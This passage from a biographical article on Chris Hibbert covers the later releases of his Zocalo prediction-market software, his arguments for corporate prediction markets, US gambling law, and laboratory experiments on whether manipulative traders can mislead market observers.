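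Releases continued for four more years. *Zocalo Prediction Markets / News* (Hibbert, 2011) lists a December 2009 version with two new kinds of experiment and pages that updated automatically as others traded. The next version, released on January 1, 2010, replaced nearly all the arithmetic. The old code stored decimal numbers inexactly, so trades always seemed to be for slightly different amounts than people had requested. Existing markets had to restart after the change. Hibbert offered to look into converting old databases if there was demand, which suggests he didn't know of many markets in progress. The last release (Zocalo, 2011) came out in April 2011 and fixed a single bug. It still had separate versions for experiments and for general prediction markets.

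He occasionally fixed the code after that. SourceForge's *Activity for Zocalo Prediction Markets* records a bug report from Dan Teca, a user who was running markets with three to five traders on a version of Java from 2018. If a trader left an order to buy and then spent the money elsewhere, the program could loop endlessly when someone accepted the order. Hibbert was surprised because he had tests for very similar cases, but he reproduced the bug and fixed it. He never packaged the fix as a release, so the 2011 version still has the bug.

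## His case for prediction markets, the manipulation experiment and the Foresight Institute

### The 2005 argument

In his February 2005 proposal for Zocalo, Hibbert argued that organisations need prediction markets because their ordinary reports are unreliable. Some managers pad their estimates to leave room in case a project's requirements change, while others lower theirs to make a proposal look better. The top executive has to guess who did which, and whether the layers of management in between made the errors worse or cancelled them out.

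Information also gets lost even when everyone is honest. Experts at a drug company spend much of their time explaining what they know to colleagues, and each person who passes it on has to shorten or rearrange it for a new audience. In a market, an expert can skip the intermediaries and trade on what she knows. If she bets on a completion date she doesn't believe in, she expects to lose.

Hibbert cited three companies whose markets had done better than their previous methods:

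- *Hewlett-Packard* ran markets on the sales of some product lines, and their forecasts were consistently more reliable than the official ones.
- *Eli Lilly* ran markets on candidate drugs. Traders correctly picked the three most successful, and the prices showed how strongly they held their views.
- *Siemens* ran markets on whether software projects would meet their schedules, and got early warning that one would finish later than management projected.

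The evidence is encouraging but thin. Hibbert took the cases from other people's reports, and he didn't say how many drugs Eli Lilly's traders had to choose from. Companies whose markets failed also had less reason to publicise them.

Hibbert heard a better example at the December 2005 conference, where Proebsting described Microsoft's first internal market. As Hibbert reported on CommerceNet's blog, the market quickly showed that a project's schedule was in serious trouble, although the same employees who were trading had assured management that it was on track. This was the distortion Hibbert had described. The project manager responded by changing the milestones, which made the bets on a delay worthless even though the traders had been right. Proebsting worded his questions more carefully after that.

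Hibbert also hoped that governments and charities would use these markets. He described a proposal by Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock for aid to poor countries, in which a funder would run a prediction market on the benefits of several possible programmes. The funder would also auction the right to carry out a programme and be paid a bonus for good results. It would then have estimates of the benefit and the cost without having to work out which experts were biased.

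He was more cautious about some other uses. When *The Economist* suggested that companies use prediction markets to forecast technology trends, he replied that someone first has to ask the right question. He thought that before the iPod, a market couldn't have shown that portable media players were worth developing. He also wanted more data before relying on a bird flu market, though he expected a sudden price rise to make somebody investigate.

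An unsigned 2005 post on CommerceNet's blog, probably also by Hibbert, argues for betting on public controversies, because two opponents have to agree on exactly what they disagree about before they can bet, and a market would publish the odds for everyone else. The climate scientist James Annan had tried to arrange a bet with Richard Lindzen, who had said that the climate was as likely to cool as to warm over the next 20 years. According to the post, Lindzen insisted on odds of 50 to 1 in his favour. Someone who thinks the chances are even should accept much less generous odds, so the writer agreed with Annan that Lindzen wasn't very confident.

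### Gambling law

Most American gambling laws were worded so broadly that a prosecutor could apply them to a real-money prediction market, and few people wanted to test this. Hibbert listed the ways that operators avoided the risk. Some used play money, the Iowa Electronic Markets limited how much anyone could stake, and others offered prizes without charging for entry. Long Bets paid winnings to the winner's chosen charity. Hibbert learned at the December conference that Google used another method for its staff, converting their earnings into lottery tickets for prizes. Traders have a reason to gamble wildly if only the top trader wins a prize, and the lottery removed that reason.

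Two developments in 2005 made Hibbert somewhat more hopeful. The World Trade Organization had ruled against American restrictions on foreign gambling companies, although he doubted that it could make the United States comply. Then TradeSports settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal futures regulator. The agency objected to TradeSports' markets in commodity prices and interest-rate decisions but didn't mention its markets in elections or Supreme Court appointments. Hibbert took this as a sign that it would leave those markets alone. He added that the agency could change its position, and that the settlement gave no protection from gambling laws.

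The CFTC later asked the public how it should regulate contracts on events. Midas Oracle's *The CFTC Readings Of The Day* lists "Chris Hibbert's libertarian take" among readings on the subject.

Since 2010 the CFTC has had a specific power to prohibit event contracts that involve gaming. It also registers exchanges, and by early 2026 one of them, Kalshi, was selling contracts on sports for real money. *Sports Event Contract Litigation Generates Bizarre Results*, an article by the law firm BCLP, describes lawsuits over whether these contracts break state gambling laws. In one case, three Native American tribes asked a California district court to stop Kalshi from offering them on tribal land. The court refused, and doubted that it could decide whether the contracts comply with federal commodities law, because Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction. A company can now run a real-money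 market openly, but it still faces Hibbert's old problem of differing state laws.

### The experiment on Zocalo

If officials act on a market's prices, someone may trade just to mislead them. In 2003, this worry helped end the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon-backed project for forecasting foreign-policy events. Critics feared that terrorists would place bets to distract attention from their real targets, although the planned market wouldn't have let anyone bet on the place or time of an attack.

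Hibbert worked with the economists Ryan Oprea, David Porter, Robin Hanson and Dorina Tila on a laboratory test of the problem, which they published in 2008 as *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* Some subjects traded tickets worth either 0 or 100. Others, the forecasters, had no information of their own and couldn't trade, but watched the market and guessed which value was correct.

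At the December 2005 conference, Hibbert showed a replay of one session of the manipulation experiment. Economists at George Mason University had run the session on Zocalo the month before, with four ordinary traders and four manipulators. Each of the eight started with two tickets and 200 units of currency, and each received a private hint about the tickets' value that had a two-thirds chance of being true.

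Each hint doubles the odds in favour of the value it points to. Someone who starts at even odds and gets a hint of 100 should think 100 is twice as likely as 0, which makes a ticket worth about 67. If six of the eight hints point to 100 and two point to 0, the odds are 16 to 1 and a ticket is worth about 94. No single trader knows this, so a price near 94 would mean that the market had combined the traders' separate information.

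In the experiment described in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), forecasters earned a fixed sum for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. The manipulators all had the same target, either 0 or 100, which the experimenters chose without regard to the true value. Each kept his trading profits and received a bonus that grew with the percentage of forecasters who guessed the target.

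Without manipulators, prices moved in the right direction but stopped well short of the value implied by all the hints together. Even so, they helped the forecasters who watched them do better than chance. When Oprea and colleagues added manipulators, they found evidence that these traders tried to push prices towards the target, but no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

This result does not prove that manipulation is harmless. A forecaster who could only answer 0 or 100 gave the same answer whether she was 51 or 99 percent sure, so manipulators could have lowered her confidence considerably without changing her guess. Manipulators also had to pay for their own trades. Buying a worthless ticket at 80 cost them 80, and because they all shared a target, each would have preferred that the others pay.

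### Manipulators with more money

Porter then worked with Cary Deck and Shengle Lin on an experiment designed to favour the manipulators. The basic market was similar, but they changed several features.

| | Oprea and colleagues | Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What manipulators knew | A hint with a two-thirds chance of being true | The true value |
| Number in the market | Four, with four ordinary traders, in the session Hibbert showed | One at most, with eight ordinary traders |
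| Starting money | The same as an ordinary trader's | Four times an ordinary trader's |
| Manipulators' pay | Trading profits and a bonus for misleading forecasters | Only the reward for misleading forecasters |
| Forecasts | A choice of 0 or 100 | An amount to invest in each outcome |

A forecaster in the second experiment divided 100 units between two events, Black and White. If she put 85 on Black, she earned 71 when Black happened and 15 when it didn't. An even split earned 50 either way. Her investment therefore showed which event she expected and how confident she was.

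Deck and colleagues ran 20 trading periods in each of three versions of the market. In the basic version, the correlation between the average price and the value implied by all the hints was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relationship. In the version with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Forecasters with experience of earlier sessions did no better than guessing, and novices did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

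The third version tested whether the manipulator's extra cash could have distorted prices by itself. A manipulator added 1,200 units to the 2,400 that the ordinary traders had between them, so Deck and colleagues gave the same total of 3,600 units to eight ordinary traders, with no manipulator. The correlation was still 0.59, which rules out the extra cash as the explanation.

Deck and colleagues changed the manipulators' knowledge, pay and numbers together, so it's hard to tell which change caused the damage. Pay is an obvious candidate, because the manipulators no longer bore the trading losses that had restrained earlier ones. Yet they made trading profits in almost 70 percent of the periods in which they were active, while the ordinary traders lost 9 percent on average. Manipulators who knew the true value could pick out bargains, so their knowledge may have mattered as much as their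 pay. There was also only one manipulator at a time, so nobody could leave the work to someone else.

The manipulators also had the advantage of experience, because Deck and colleagues chose them from the better earners in the earlier sessions and matched them against first-time traders. The experiment had only one session of each version, so the comparison depends on three groups of eight ordinary traders, and one unusual group could have affected it a lot.

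Even in the manipulated market, the order book contained some useful information. Manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but posted only 22 percent of the bids and offers. The forecasters who earned the most watched the balance between standing bids and offers and paid little attention to prices. Hibbert had seen in 2005 that this balance might be useful. His experimental subjects saw only the current orders, but he built his replay to show the orders standing at the time of every trade, hoping to reveal how much interest there was on each side.

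The balance of bids and offers is hard to interpret, though. When a manipulator was active, offers outnumbered bids by an average of 4.0 if a share was worth nothing and by 1.9 if it was worth 100. A forecaster who bet on the side with more orders would usually have chosen the wrong event when the share was worth 100. She would have needed to know what imbalance was normal, and a manipulator who knew that people were watching the orders could post misleading ones.

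### Whether manipulators attract better-informed traders

Hanson answers that a manipulator gives other traders a reason to correct the price. If a coupon is worth 70 cents on the best available evidence and a manipulator pushes its price down to 50, anyone who finds that evidence can expect to make 20 cents on each coupon they buy. A bigger distortion makes the research more profitable.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) modeled this mathematically in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. Their manipulator has a target price and suffers a loss that grows with the square of the price's distance from it. The other traders know only the target's average and how much it varies. They allow for the average, so it doesn't affect prices. Because they can't allow for the variation, the manipulator sometimes trades at a bad price and loses money to better-informed traders. The prospect of that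 profit encourages traders to become informed, so greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average.

The unsigned CommerceNet post on climate bets gives a short version of the same argument, so Hibbert probably accepted it by 2005. The argument depends on traders being able to get better information and having enough money to act on it. Neither laboratory experiment tested the first condition, because the experimenters handed out the hints and nobody could buy another. The ordinary traders in Deck and colleagues' market could not respond to a bad price by doing more research, so their failure to correct it is weak evidence about markets where people can. But a manipulator in a real market may be much richer than anyone who knows the truth.

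Evidence from working markets is mixed. Deck and colleagues cited a study of political betting markets by Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf, who found that prices moved after almost every attack but soon returned close to their earlier levels. In 2025 the economists Rasooly and Rozzi deliberately shocked prices in 817 prediction markets and still found effects 60 days later. This is a difficulty for Hanson's argument, since two months should be long enough for an informed trader to notice a profitable mistake. Perhaps many of the mistakes were too small to be worth correcting. Smart, Mark and colleagues studied the question with simulated traders in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

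An accurate market can also fail to help if decision-makers don't trust it. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which managers chose policies after seeing market prices. They underused the prices when manipulators were present, and mere suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none. For a company using a market as Hibbert proposed, managers' trust in the prices may therefore matter nearly as much as the prices' accuracy.

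### The Foresight Institute and the Foresight Exchange

Hibbert's clearest public link with the Foresight Institute is a panel on prediction markets, which the institute released as an undated episode of its podcast, Foresight Institute Radio. He represented Agoric. Hanson introduced the subject, and speakers from the forecasting site Metaculus, the betting platform Augur and Replication Markets then described their projects. Hibbert and Martin Köppelmann of Gnosis, another company in the field, finished by discussing the challenges ahead.

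The session's topics included "oracle problems" and "beauty contests". An oracle is whatever tells a smart contract how a real-world event turned out. The contract can pay the winners automatically only if that information is correct. A beauty contest is a market in which people bet on what others will think rather than on what is true.

The Foresight Exchange, originally called Idea Futures, was a play-money site where anyone could propose a claim and a human judge settled the bets. In his June 1996 web page *Idea Futures*, Hanson credits Sean Morgan with starting the site and says that more than 1,500 players were betting on over 200 questions. He names Ideosphere as the developers' business and Kumo Software as Ideosphere's owner, and doesn't mention the Foresight Institute. The shared word "Foresight" alone is poor evidence that the Exchange and the Institute were connected.

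Hibbert probably judged at least one of the exchange's claims. In another unsigned post on CommerceNet's blog from 2005, the author says he judged "WTOGam", a claim about Antigua's WTO case against American gambling laws. Hibbert announced the release of Zocalo on the same blog at about the same time, and had discussed the WTO case in his proposal. But the blog seems to have had several authors, so someone else may have written the post.

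Whoever the judge was, he had a difficult job. The WTO's appeals body had overruled parts of the original decision, upheld others and declined to rule on the rest. The gambling-law professor Nelson Rose told Taipei Times (2005) that both governments could call this a victory. He thought the United States had done better, because the appeals body accepted that a country can make an exception to trade rules if it proves it needs special laws to protect public morals. The judge read the 143-page decision and consulted at least one expert. He ruled that the appeals body had upheld the original decision on much narrower grounds, and admitted that the claim "could have gone either way".

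Hibbert returned to disputed claims in 2006, after an argument over TradeSports' contract on North Korean missile launches. He thought that an exchange should never pay both sides of a bet, because doing so would lead traders to protest about many more close calls. Peter (2006), in *Tradesports Claim Definition*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, disagreed. He accepted that total payouts should normally equal what traders had paid for well-written claims, but saw little reason to follow that rule in every case. Hibbert's rule protects the exchange from repeated appeals, but when the wording really is ambiguous, one group of traders loses money because of someone else's bad drafting.

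His connection with the extropians, a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, is looser. Hanson published an early article on betting markets in their magazine, *Extropy*, in the winter of 1991–92, according to a footnote in a law article by Bell. Hibbert cited Bell's article in his 2005 proposal, along with a 1999 piece from *Extropy Online* about running the Foresight Exchange. He therefore knew some of the movement's writing on prediction markets, but these citations don't prove that he was a member.
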